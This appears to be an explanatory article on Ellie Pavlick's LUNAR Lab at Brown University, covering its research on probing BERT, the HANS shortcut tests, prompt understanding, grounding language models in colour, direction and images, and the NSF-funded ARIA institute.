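# Ellie Pavlick's LUNAR Lab at Brown University and its research on how language models work

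## What is the LUNAR Lab, and who works there?

The Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab is a research group at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick founded it in 2018 and leads it. The lab mainly studies language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to learn what they represent about language and the world and which internal steps produce their answers. On a personal web page, Pavlick gives the lab two aims, to understand how language "works" and to build computational models that "understand language the way that humans do". The second aim is difficult, and most of the lab's papers address the first, often by analyzing the inner workings of models that other people built. The lab also compares those models with people, so its co-authors include cognitive scientists and neuroscientists as well as programmers.

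### From paraphrase to a lab

Pavlick earned undergraduate degrees in economics and saxophone performance, according to Brown Alumni Magazine, and then a doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania under Chris Callison-Burch. In her doctoral work, she studied when one piece of language implies another.

The Paraphrase Database is an automatically built list of word and phrase pairs intended as paraphrases, though many don't mean quite the same thing. In *Compositional Lexical Semantics in Natural Language Inference* (2017), Pavlick trained a classifier to label all 24 million pairs by how their meanings relate, such as equivalence, one-way implication or mutual exclusion. Adding these labels measurably improved an existing inference system's performance.

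Such systems perform natural language inference (NLI), which older papers call recognizing textual entailment. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether a person who read the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. The usual answers are entailment, contradiction and unknown. For example, one standard dataset pairs the premise "A couple of white dogs are running along a beach" with the hypothesis "Two dogs are playing on the beach" and labels the pair entailment. The hypothesis doesn't strictly follow, since the dogs could be running from a bear, but the label is based on what people would infer.

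That example comes from a 2016 paper by Pavlick and Callison-Burch, *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, which challenged the common assumption that an adjective narrows its noun. Under that assumption, little dogs are a subset of dogs, so "dog" should not imply "little dog". The two researchers took sentences from news, image captions, internet forums and fiction, inserted one adjective into each, and asked three people to score from 1 to 5 whether the new sentence still held. They discarded the pairs on which people disagreed too much, which left 5,560. If someone has a baby, people readily accept that it is a little baby, but if someone has control, "little control" contradicts it. Since the adjective is the same in both cases, a list of adjectives and their effects can't determine whether the new sentence holds, and a reader also needs to know things like what babies are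 normally like.

The systems then classified 387 pairs that they had not seen. Always answering "not entailed" would score about 85%. The best system, a neural network of a type that predates today's, scored 87%. Memorising the most common answer for each adjective in the training data would score 92%, close to the 93% agreement between people, so the systems had failed to learn even this crude habit. These were 2016 systems with about 4,500 training examples, and their scores don't show how current models would do. The method was to change one thing in a sentence, knowing in advance what the change should do, and check whether the system's answer matched. The lab later used the same approach on much stronger models, most famously in a test called HANS.

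Pavlick joined Brown in July 2018 after a year at Google Research in New York. The Brown Daily Herald's *New CS professor Pavlick seeks to unite tech, language* reported that the lab already had an unusual number of students for its age that autumn, including Aaron Traylor, Albert Webson and Roma Patel. Pavlick told the newspaper that academic research only had to be finished "before I die", whereas ambitious research at Google meant a three-year plan.

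### Language models in brief

In October 2018 Google released BERT, the language model the lab did much of its early work on. Older kinds of systems soon fell out of use.

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the output is right more often. Language models are trained to predict words in text. GPT models predict the next word, while BERT predicts words that its trainers have blanked out. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words and assigns each position a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer updates every vector.

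Inside each layer, attention heads carry information between positions. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb has to be "are" because of "keys", several words back. An attention head can copy the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The head scores the positions available to it for relevance and adds in a mix of their contents, weighted by the scores. The layer's other main part, the feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately. The vector that a network computes for a word at a given layer is the network's representation of that word. Much of the lab's research is about what those vectors contain and which components put it there.

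Training usually has two phases. In pretraining, the longer and more expensive phase, the model learns to predict words in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights for a particular task, using a smaller set of examples such as NLI pairs with their correct answers. When a fine-tuned model makes mistakes, either phase may be the cause, and finding out which takes extra experiments.

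### The Google connection

Pavlick kept ties to Google after moving to Brown. Google Research lists papers by Pavlick and its own staff on what BERT's layers encode, how fine-tuning changes them, and how word frequency affects BERT's grammar. It also lists MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Researchers can use them to check whether a finding holds for BERT in general or only for one training run. A company can train a model 25 times much more easily than a university can.

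Two of the Google papers deal with what models get wrong in use. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, found that two models with the same 92% accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to could differ widely in how far they leaned on gender stereotypes about jobs, and that the cures had costs: randomly switching off parts of the network during training cut the measured correlation in the largest BERT from 0.37 to 0.10, but accuracy fell from 93% to 88%. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, estimated that about 21% of the unanswerable questions in a set of real search queries rest on an assumption that the source text does not bear out, and the five people in their preference study liked answers that pointed to the bad assumption better than a bare "unanswerable". (Google's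 search engine, asked the title question in January 2021, answered Thomas Edison.)

It is unclear whether Pavlick still works at Google DeepMind. Pavlick's personal page lists a post there as research scientist, but it also gives an outdated rank, assistant professor. The Brown University faculty page has the current titles: Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor of Computer Science, associate professor of linguistics, associate chair of the department, and director of a national AI institute. It does not mention Google. Brown Alumni Magazine still described Pavlick as a DeepMind research scientist in December 2025, so the post was probably current then. The only source from 2026 is a page at Colby College, which repeats the wording of the personal page, including the old rank.

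### Students and their subjects

The lab's students have worked on a wide range of topics, according to their joint papers with Pavlick in the computer science bibliography dblp. Of the first three students, Webson worked on separating what a phrase refers to from its political connotations ("undocumented workers" against "illegal aliens"), and later on whether models understand the instructions people give them. Patel worked on instructions for robots and on whether text-only models can map words such as "left" onto a simple world. Traylor studied how networks learn logical words like "and" and "or", and later compared transformers with the brain circuits that control working memory. Brown University's *Lab Alumni* page records that Traylor completed a computer science PhD in 2024 and went to Microsoft Research. It also lists Alyssa Loo, who worked with Webson on prompts as an undergraduate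 and now works in AI research at Google.

Charles Lovering tried to predict which features of its training data a model will rely on, and looked for human concepts inside a program that plays the board game Hex. Dylan Ebert studied whether the paths of moving objects contain information about what verbs mean. Tian Yun and Apoorv Khandelwal have worked on models that combine images with text. Sam Musker tested whether GPT-3 and GPT-4 treat causes and effects as part of a word's meaning, as people do.

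Jack Merullo and Michael Lepori did much of the work on model internals. Merullo traced how components of a transformer pass information along and found that some components do the same job in different tasks. Pavlick and the Brown vision scientist Thomas Serre advised Lepori, who looked for subnetworks, which are subsets of a model's weights that handle one part of a problem.

Lab members also helped build models. BigScience, an open collaboration of hundreds of researchers that the company Hugging Face coordinated, aimed to give people outside the big companies large models they could inspect. Webson was the second author of the 2021 paper on T0, a model that BigScience fine-tuned on many tasks written as ordinary instructions so that it could attempt new tasks. Pavlick and Webson both co-authored the paper on BLOOM, the multilingual model with 176 billion parameters that followed in 2022.

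### What a university can afford to train

Most academics don't pretrain models and assume they can't. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *$100K or 100 Days*, first surveying 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training. A typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and some could use them for weeks. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting machines in the cloud, and only 17% reported pretraining models, all with under a billion parameters. These percentages are rough because the survey was shared by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and most respondents were PhD students.

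Next they measured how long it would take to retrain well-known models on such hardware with the original training recipe. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. On four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, it would take 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best combination of efficiency methods. Some of these methods make the code run faster. Others save memory, for example by splitting the model's data among the GPUs. The memory-saving methods often sped up training, even though they are supposed to slow it down, because the freed memory let each GPU process more text at once.

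| Hardware (approximate price) | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 RTX 3090 ($4,000) | 109 days | 1,040 days | 7,157 days |
| 4 A100 ($85,000) | 18 days | 71 days | 170 days |
| 4 H100 ($130,000) | 8 days | 31 days | 69 days |
| 8 H100 ($250,000) | 4 days | 15 days | 32 days |

The paper's title comes from the first column, where a lab can pay over $100,000 and wait about a week, or pay $4,000 and wait over 100 days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated these times from a few training steps on random data, and they warn that real runs may have extra overhead. The table still gives a fair idea of which models a university lab can train. A university group can pretrain a billion-parameter model several times with one ingredient changed, which is what a controlled experiment needs. A single run of a seven-billion-parameter model on four A100s would take almost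 half a year. The lab depends on what others choose to release for any model near the size of a commercial one.

### ARIA

Pavlick's largest project by budget is now the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding with $20 million from October 2025 to September 2030. NSF announced it in July 2025 as part of a $100 million round for AI institutes. Pavlick directs it, and the Brown computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian is co-director. Brown University lists researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Dartmouth, New York University, Berkeley, the Santa Fe Institute and several other institutions on the team, and Google is one of the outside collaborators. Dartmouth will work on putting AI into devices and wearable sensors that offer personal assessment and help, according to Dartmouth News' *Dartmouth Joins New National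 Center on AI and Mental Health* (2025).

The lab, which studies language, chose to work on mental health mainly because the problem is hard. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown awarded $20 million to lead artificial intelligence research institute*, Pavlick said that the field concentrates the "really big, really hard problems that current AI can't handle". An assistant for someone in distress has to understand that person and predict how its words will affect them. The choice was also practical, because people already take such troubles to chatbots, whether or not the chatbots were designed for it. The team submitted its proposal years before the award, so the choice predates much of the recent alarm over chatbots and suicide. Michael Frank, a Brown neuroscientist on the team, said the goal is to assist human therapists rather than replace them. Pavlick has said that part of the job is to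 work out which systems should not exist.

Trust is the reason for studying model internals here. Pavlick argues that an assistant in this setting must be open about why it makes its recommendations, so someone has to be able to find out why. The project therefore aims to develop new methods for describing an AI system's internal processing, according to the grant summary posted by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. This work is listed under instructability; the other two headings are grounding and alignment. The summary does not explain how a description of attention heads would become something that a patient or a therapist can use.

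At ARIA's launch meeting on November 20 and 21, 2025, researchers discussed interpretability (the study of how AI systems arrive at their responses), how to involve patients and clinicians in design, and a rating of mental health AI in the style of Consumer Reports (Brown University, 2025). The institute's home page, ARIA's *Advancing AI that improves human wellbeing*, lists four themes: assistants with a working model of the world, simulated people on whom to test AI systems before release, trust over the course of a long interaction, and work with patients, clinicians and policymakers. The page has no separate heading for interpretability and gives no results.

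## Do language models use linguistic structure or take shortcuts?

In 2019 Pavlick co-wrote several papers on BERT whose results are hard to reconcile. Two found that BERT's vectors contain much of what a linguist would note about a sentence, such as which word is the subject and what "it" refers to. Another found that BERT, after fine-tuning on NLI, treats "The judge called the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer called the judge". Both lines of work had support from JSALT, a 2018 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, and shared some researchers. Much of the lab's later research on model behavior helps explain how both results can be true.

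### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's vectors without changing the network. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using only the vectors, the vectors contain information about parts of speech.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, put eight standard language tasks into one format, which they called edge probing. They ran a sentence through the frozen model and selected one or two words or phrases from it, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream". The probe received only the vectors for those words, combined the vectors for each word or phrase into one, and predicted a label, in this case that the ice cream is the thing eaten. The probe could use information about the rest of the sentence only if the model had already mixed it into those vectors.

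Some labels are easy to guess without context. For example, "Disney" is usually an organization. So the researchers also trained probes on the model's vectors before they included any context. The difference between the scores with and without context measures how much context adds. The scores below are F1, which has a maximum of 100. Missed labels and false ones both lower it.

| Task | An example of what the probe must decide | Word alone | BERT-large |
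| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | "atmosphere" is the subject in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | "Disney" is an organization | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | Mary is the pusher in "Mary pushed John" | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "it" refers to Disney | 75.7 | 91.4 |
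| Relations | "work" is the destination in "Mary is walking to work" | 56.2 | 82.4 |
| Proto-roles (newer dataset) | Mary is aware of pushing John | 81.6 | 84.1 |

Context helped a lot with grammar but much less with the finer distinctions in meaning in the last row. On a separate set of pronoun puzzles that can't be solved by grammar, BERT-large scored only 61.4, compared with 53.0 for the words without context, with an uncertainty of about six points.

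The high scores are also weaker evidence of sentence structure than they appear, because neighboring words alone can account for much of them. Tenney and colleagues tested ELMo, an older network, and found that a probe given just one neighboring word on each side closes 72% of the gap between the word-alone score and ELMo's full score. The rest of the gap seems to involve longer distances. ELMo's score for linking a word to its grammatical head fell only 7 points when the two were eight words further apart.

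### Does BERT work in stages?

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, then asked where in BERT each kind of information sits. They located it in two ways. One lets the probe read a weighted mix of all the layers, learns the weights along with the probe, and takes the average layer number under those weights. The other trains a series of probes, where each new probe can read one more layer than the last, and credits every layer with the improvement it brings. If S(ℓ) is the score of the probe that reads layers 0 to ℓ, and L is the top layer, the "expected layer" is

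E = Σ ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / [S(L) − S(0)], summed over ℓ from 1 to L.

Suppose the score starts at 80, rises to 90 with layer 1 and 94 with layer 2, and then stays flat. The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4) / 14, or about 1.3.

By this measure, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Engineers had traditionally built language software in roughly that order, with each stage feeding the next, hence the paper's title. The order is an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked" Toronto, the probes first labeled "Toronto" as a city. They switched to labeling it as an organization, the team, only in later layers, after they had identified Toronto as what the player "smoked."

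A task's position in the network depends heavily on the measure. In the 24-layer BERT, the expected layer for parts of speech was about 3, while the layer calculated from the mixing weights was about 12. For coreference, the two figures were about 9 and 16.

Later researchers found more problems with both the measures and the order. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, pointed out that mixing weights partly reflect the size of a layer's vectors. XLNet, a relative of BERT, has tiny vectors in its bottom layers, so a probe has to give those layers a large weight for them to have much effect. BERT's vectors are much more even in size, so this problem affects comparisons between models more than the original result. Fayyaz and colleagues instead probed each layer separately and measured how compactly the labels could be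 encoded with the help of its vectors, which favors information that is easy to extract. They found that linguistic information was in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA, another relative. They suspect this is because of the training task, since BERT and XLNet have to recover the original words at the top of the network, while ELECTRA has to spot words that don't belong.

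Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured only what each layer adds to the one before it. Across seven BERT models, each for a different language, the first three of twelve layers supplied about three quarters of the gain on parts of speech. They also checked two orderings that a pipeline should produce. A word's grammatical parent tended to emerge before its grandparent, as expected. But a word's unusual part of speech, which should take more context to work out, emerged earlier than its usual one. Neither ordering was consistent across the seven models.

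The rough order has nonetheless survived a direct re-test. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reported a similar one for a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT, although the information for a single task was spread over many layers. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) covered 25 models, up to the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but probed for only two things: which word stands at a position, and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. Probes could read inflection throughout the network, while the word's identity was clear in the early layers and faded with depth. That doesn't settle whether newer models follow the pipeline's order. For BERT, it seems fair to keep "grammar tends to come before meaning" and drop the picture of separate stages, which the expected layer was never precise enough to show. (The lab also took probes outside language: Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in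 *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, found that the game-playing program AlphaZero encodes concepts for short-term endgame planning in Hex best in its final layers, and long-term ones in the middle.)

A more basic objection is that a probe finds information a network encodes, but later layers may not use it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick gave this warning, and newer evidence supports it. *Echoes of BERT* found that some models strongly compress their middle layers, where probes still identify inflection with high accuracy but altering the vectors changes the output less. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probing for syntax fails to explain how well models do on targeted tests of grammar. Changing the network's internal values and observing the output, as the lab did later, is a stronger test. An easier one is to check the model's answers on sentences where relying on structure and taking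 a shortcut would lead to different answers.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a set of sentences and called it HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. They suspected that NLI systems rely on three heuristics:

- Lexical overlap: a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to imply "The doctor paid the actor".
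- Subsequence: a premise implies any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to imply "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to imply "The artist slept".

Ordinary test data can't reveal these heuristics. A system that only checks for shared words will correctly answer that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it will also wrongly answer that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it. In MNLI, the large crowdsourced NLI dataset on which most systems trained, 2,158 examples support the overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against it, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a model could learn a separate rule about "not" and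 keep the heuristic.

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. In half of them, a heuristic gives the wrong answer. They chose nouns and verbs that combine freely, so that a system couldn't get the answer from facts such as that books don't read students. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS it was almost always right when the answer was entailment. When the answer was non-entailment, it scored 0% on pairs with the subject and object swapped, 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 49% on pairs that required recognizing that an "if" clause might not be true. Random guessing would score 50%. The three older systems in the study mostly scored under 10% on such cases.

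The sentences are harder than MNLI's. Three linguists averaged 97% on them, but 95 crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailment pairs (75%) and non-entailment pairs (77%), so the difficulty didn't lead them to make the models' mistake.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. Earlier tests had shown that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, so it very likely had the information to tell who called whom. But nothing in MNLI showed that this information mattered for inference. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed (84.4% against 84.1%).

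BERT could have succeeded by memorizing the templates, so they also trained it with some types of example held out. It learned to separate "certainly" from "probably" without having seen those templates. But it scored 0% on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis. It had learned a new shortcut, probably because the passives left in its training data were all examples of non-entailment. On an outside test with comparisons such as "more nasty than", the extra training helped dramatically with short sentences but only modestly with long ones. A follow-up, *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), added training sentences with the subject and object swapped. BERT's accuracy on pairs that depend on word order rose from 28% to 73%, and it also improved on constructions that weren't in the added data. This is better evidence than the original experiment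 that BERT already had some general grasp of syntax.

Results from a single trained BERT are weak evidence for any of these conclusions. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned the same BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the random choices. MNLI scores all fell within about a point of each other, while accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of check to pretraining. It also provides a statistical procedure that resamples both the trained models and the test examples, so that the margin of error includes variation between training runs.

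### When a model takes the shortcut

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, addressed the conflict between the results from probes and HANS. They hypothesized that whether a fine-tuned model relies on a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract from the pretrained vectors and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it.

The researchers set up tasks in which a target feature determines the right answer and a spurious feature usually accompanies it. Only counterexamples, which contain the spurious feature without the target, show which feature matters. The researchers varied how common counterexamples were and measured how easy each feature was to extract by how compactly a probe could encode its labels. These two factors predicted which feature the model used, on both artificial sequences and English grammar. A few counterexamples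 were enough for the model to use the target when it was about as easy to extract as the spurious feature, but when it was much harder, the model kept using the spurious feature until counterexamples became common.

By this account, BERT fails on HANS even though it encodes subjects and objects, because shared words are easier to pick up and only 261 of MNLI's roughly 393,000 pairs are counterexamples. The account also explains why a high probe score is a poor guide to behavior. It shows that a feature is available, but whether the model uses that feature depends on how it compares with other available features.

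If robustness depends on counterexamples, training on model-written text could reduce it, because a model that relies on a shortcut might write examples in which the shortcut works. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested this with Meta's Llama-2-7B in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*. They fine-tuned one copy to classify MNLI pairs and another to write new ones, then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 generated pairs. They expected MNLI scores to rise and HANS scores to fall.

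That happened clearly at only one of six starting points, a classifier already trained on 20,000 real examples. In most settings, real MNLI data raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than synthetic data did, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had feared. This may be because the shortcut was barely more reliable in the synthetic data. Full word overlap was about twice as common there, but it was more common under every label, and about 92% of the pairs with full overlap were entailments, compared with 90% in the original data. When Zhang and Pavlick deliberately selected synthetic data in which overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on the relevant HANS cases fell toward zero. They tested only one mid-sized model and one bias, and a generator with a stronger bias could do more harm.

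### Nonsense instructions

People now usually give a model a task by writing an instruction, or prompt, rather than fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models do well because they understand the instruction, using more than 30 handwritten prompts for NLI. Some described the task properly, some were misleading (for instance, asking about something other than inference), and some were irrelevant, such as a remark about how long to boil fish flakes for stock.

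With a handful of training examples, models often learned just as fast from irrelevant or misleading prompts as from good ones. This was also true of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned T0 often gave good answers under bad prompts even with no examples. The models were much more sensitive to the answer words. Replacing "yes" and "no" with arbitrary words, or reversing them, made performance much worse. Webson and Pavlick concluded that the gains from prompting might not come from models understanding instructions the way people do.

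But they hadn't tested any people. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) did so in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts? It's Complicated*. Given an irrelevant instruction, people ignored it, guessed that the task was inference, and did well. So the earlier argument was wrong to treat a model's good performance under an irrelevant prompt as a sign that it works differently from people. When the instruction was misleading, people followed it, even though it was an odd thing to ask, while the models tended to carry on with inference. The part of the argument based on misleading instructions therefore still held, at least for the models of the time.

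### How people answer

HANS was safer than the prompt study in this respect because it included a check of human answers. NLI datasets usually give each pair a single correct label, but *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) showed that one label often misrepresents human judgments. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took about 500 pairs from five datasets and had 50 people rate each one on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. If disagreement were just carelessness, the ratings should gather around one point as more came in. For about a fifth of the pairs, two clusters fit the ratings better than one, and the split persisted with more raters and more surrounding context. Models that spread probability over several labels did not reliably do so on the pairs where people disagreed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued that models should have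 to predict the full distribution of human judgments.

People also share some of the models' biases. In *How Well Do NLI Models Capture Verb Veridicality?*, Ross and Pavlick (2019) found that people tend to take what follows a verb like "said" or "hoped" as true more often than linguistic theory predicts, and that BERT has the same bias more strongly.

The lab's later comparisons therefore test people and models side by side. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) gave both groups analogies between ordinary words and strings of letters or symbols. To complete the pattern, they had to work out which relation between the words the strings reflected, a mapping that is unlikely to appear in training text. The best models matched people in several conditions. But changes in the presentation and distracting material affected models and people differently,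 so they probably used different methods even when their scores were equal. Musker and colleagues take the models as evidence of how analogy could arise from general learning, but doubt that people do it the same way.

In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) tested models on problems with exact answers, such as graph coloring, in which connected points must get different colors. These problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Each problem appeared in textbook wording, as an everyday task such as planning a party, and with its rules inverted. The underlying mathematics was the same, so a solver that had grasped the structure should have done equally well on all three versions. Models solved the textbook versions more often, whichever prompting method the researchers tried. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate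 steps before answering, did better overall, but their accuracy still varied a good deal with the wording.

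## Can a model trained on text have concepts and meanings?

A model whose answers change when a puzzle is reworded may have a poor grasp of what the words mean. Some researchers go further and argue that a model trained only on text can't grasp the meaning of any word, however good its answers are.

The argument concerns grounding, the connection between words and the non-linguistic things they are about. The lab most often responds to the version Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave in 2020, and Pavlick quotes its premises in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023). Bender and Koller define linguistic meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker wants to communicate. They argue that training on text can't teach meaning because text contains only the language.

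An older version of the question concerns symbols, which are discrete tokens that a system combines by rules. *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics* illustrates it with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese receives Chinese symbols and uses a rulebook to choose which symbols to send back. The replies may be perfect, but the person understands none of them, because the rulebook only connects symbols to other symbols. Language models compute with vectors instead, and Mollo and Millière (2023) raised the same question about vectors in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

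The lab looked for a part of this question that experiments could test. A model might not learn from text which way north is, but it could learn that north is opposite south and a quarter turn from east. A person who knows these relations can work out the other directions after learning where north is. Similarly, if a language model has learned the right relations between words, a few examples should be enough to connect a whole set of words to what they refer to in the world.

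### Colors and compass points

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried this with four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion). The models could only read text, so the "worlds" had to be text too. For directions, the model saw a grid of zeros containing a single 1 and had to give the 1's position with a word such as "left" or "northeast". For colors, it saw an RGB code, the three numbers that specify a color on a screen, and had to name the color. The codes came from a dataset of 367 named colors. The models learned the task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights.

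In one test, the prompt contained 20 labeled grids and then a new grid for the model to label. A harder test left some of the words out of the prompt. For example, the prompt might include north, east and northeast, and the model then had to name south, west or southwest. For colors, the prompt contained the six primary and secondary colors plus 57 shades close to one of them, such as red, and the model then had to name colors outside that range, such as navy blue.

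GPT-3 had probably seen tables of color codes in training, so a right answer could be plain memory. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds. In a rotated world "red" belongs to some other code, but every color keeps its relations to the others. They also scrambled the words at random, which destroys the relations. A model that uses the relations should do equally well in the true and rotated worlds and badly in the scrambled one. GPT-3's scores followed this pattern:

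| What GPT-3 had to name | True world | Rotated | Scrambled | Guessing among the right kind of word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position in a new grid (left, top...) | 45% | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| Compass point in a new grid | 43% | 46% | 18% | 13% |
| Position word not in the examples | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass point not in the examples | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Color not in the examples | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

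All the GPT-2 models scored between 6% and 14% in the true worlds. GPT-3 answered with the right kind of word 98% of the time, while the smallest GPT-2 model often failed to do so. GPT-3's color answers were also closer than its score suggests. On average, they were 96 units from the true color in RGB space, compared with 175 for a random color name.

The last three rows matter most, because GPT-3 had to produce words that the examples never used. Memorization can't easily explain why it did as well in the rotated worlds as in the original ones. But it was wrong about seven times in ten, and the scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". (The paper's text puts the color score at over 40%, but its table gives 23%.) Patel and Pavlick also point out that few concepts are this easy to represent in text. Three numbers capture a color fairly well, but they can't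 capture what a dog looks like.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had already compared models' representations of color words with a color space based on human perception. Pavlick, a co-author, describes the match as generally good, except for words like "orange" and "violet" that have other senses. Those exceptions make sense, because "orange" is also a fruit, and a model trained on text that uses both senses shouldn't represent the word purely as a color.

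### Feeding pictures to a text-only model

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used real images in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They took GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, and an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors. They froze both and trained only a linear map between them, in which each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. They trained the map on three million captioned images. GPT-J received the mapped vectors as if they were words, followed by "A picture of", and had to write the caption.

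A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten a space, but it has no further layers for more complex computation. If this is enough to produce good captions, the two networks must already organize much of the same information in similar ways.

The encoders differed in how much language they had learned from. CLIP had trained on pictures with full captions, and NF-ResNet on pictures with category labels. BEIT had learned to fill in hidden patches of pictures, without any language.

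| Image encoder | Caption score | Captions naming the right animal | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| Untrained NF-ResNet | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | 37.0% |

The caption score rewards informative words that people also used for the picture. With CLIP, the frozen models beat a version that scored 38.7, in which Merullo and colleagues also tuned the image encoder and added trainable parts to GPT-J. BEIT's mistakes were reasonable. When its captions named the wrong animal, that animal had about as many traits in common with the real one, such as claws or stripes, as the wrong animals named with the other encoders did. Pavlick gives the example of calling a tennis racket a baseball bat. After extra training on category labels, BEIT's caption score rose to 45.3,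 so the lack of language in its earlier training, rather than its design, had held it back.

BEIT is the important case for the grounding argument because it was trained without text, whereas any resemblance between CLIP and a language model could come from the captions CLIP was trained on. GPT-J, which was trained without images, still received information from BEIT about what was in a picture, but only general information. It did worse on questions about pictures with BEIT's input than with no picture at all.

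The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-J had connected its words to anything before the map existed. The map for CLIP has over 12 million weights, and it learned from captions that people wrote which image vectors go with which words. Merullo and colleagues add that GPT-J can seem to recognize more in an image than it does. Once it has written "the beach", it may add "building a sandcastle" because those words often go together, whether or not the image shows a sandcastle. *The Vector Grounding Problem* cites evidence that language and vision models arrive at increasingly similar geometries as they get larger.

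### Does training on images help?

If a lack of images kept models from learning meaning, adding images should improve their representations of words. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* with two models related to BERT. VideoBERT was trained on cooking videos and their speech, and VisualBERT on captioned photographs. For each model, they trained a second version on the same text without the visuals, then compared the two versions on text-only tasks.

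The models trained with images differed little from those trained on text alone. On questions of physical common sense, such as whether to remove gloss from furniture with steel wool or a cotton ball, the models trained with images usually did better, but by at most about three points. On probes for who did what to whom, the two kinds of model differed by about half a point. Both encoded almost perfectly whether a "knife" in the text was sharp or dull.

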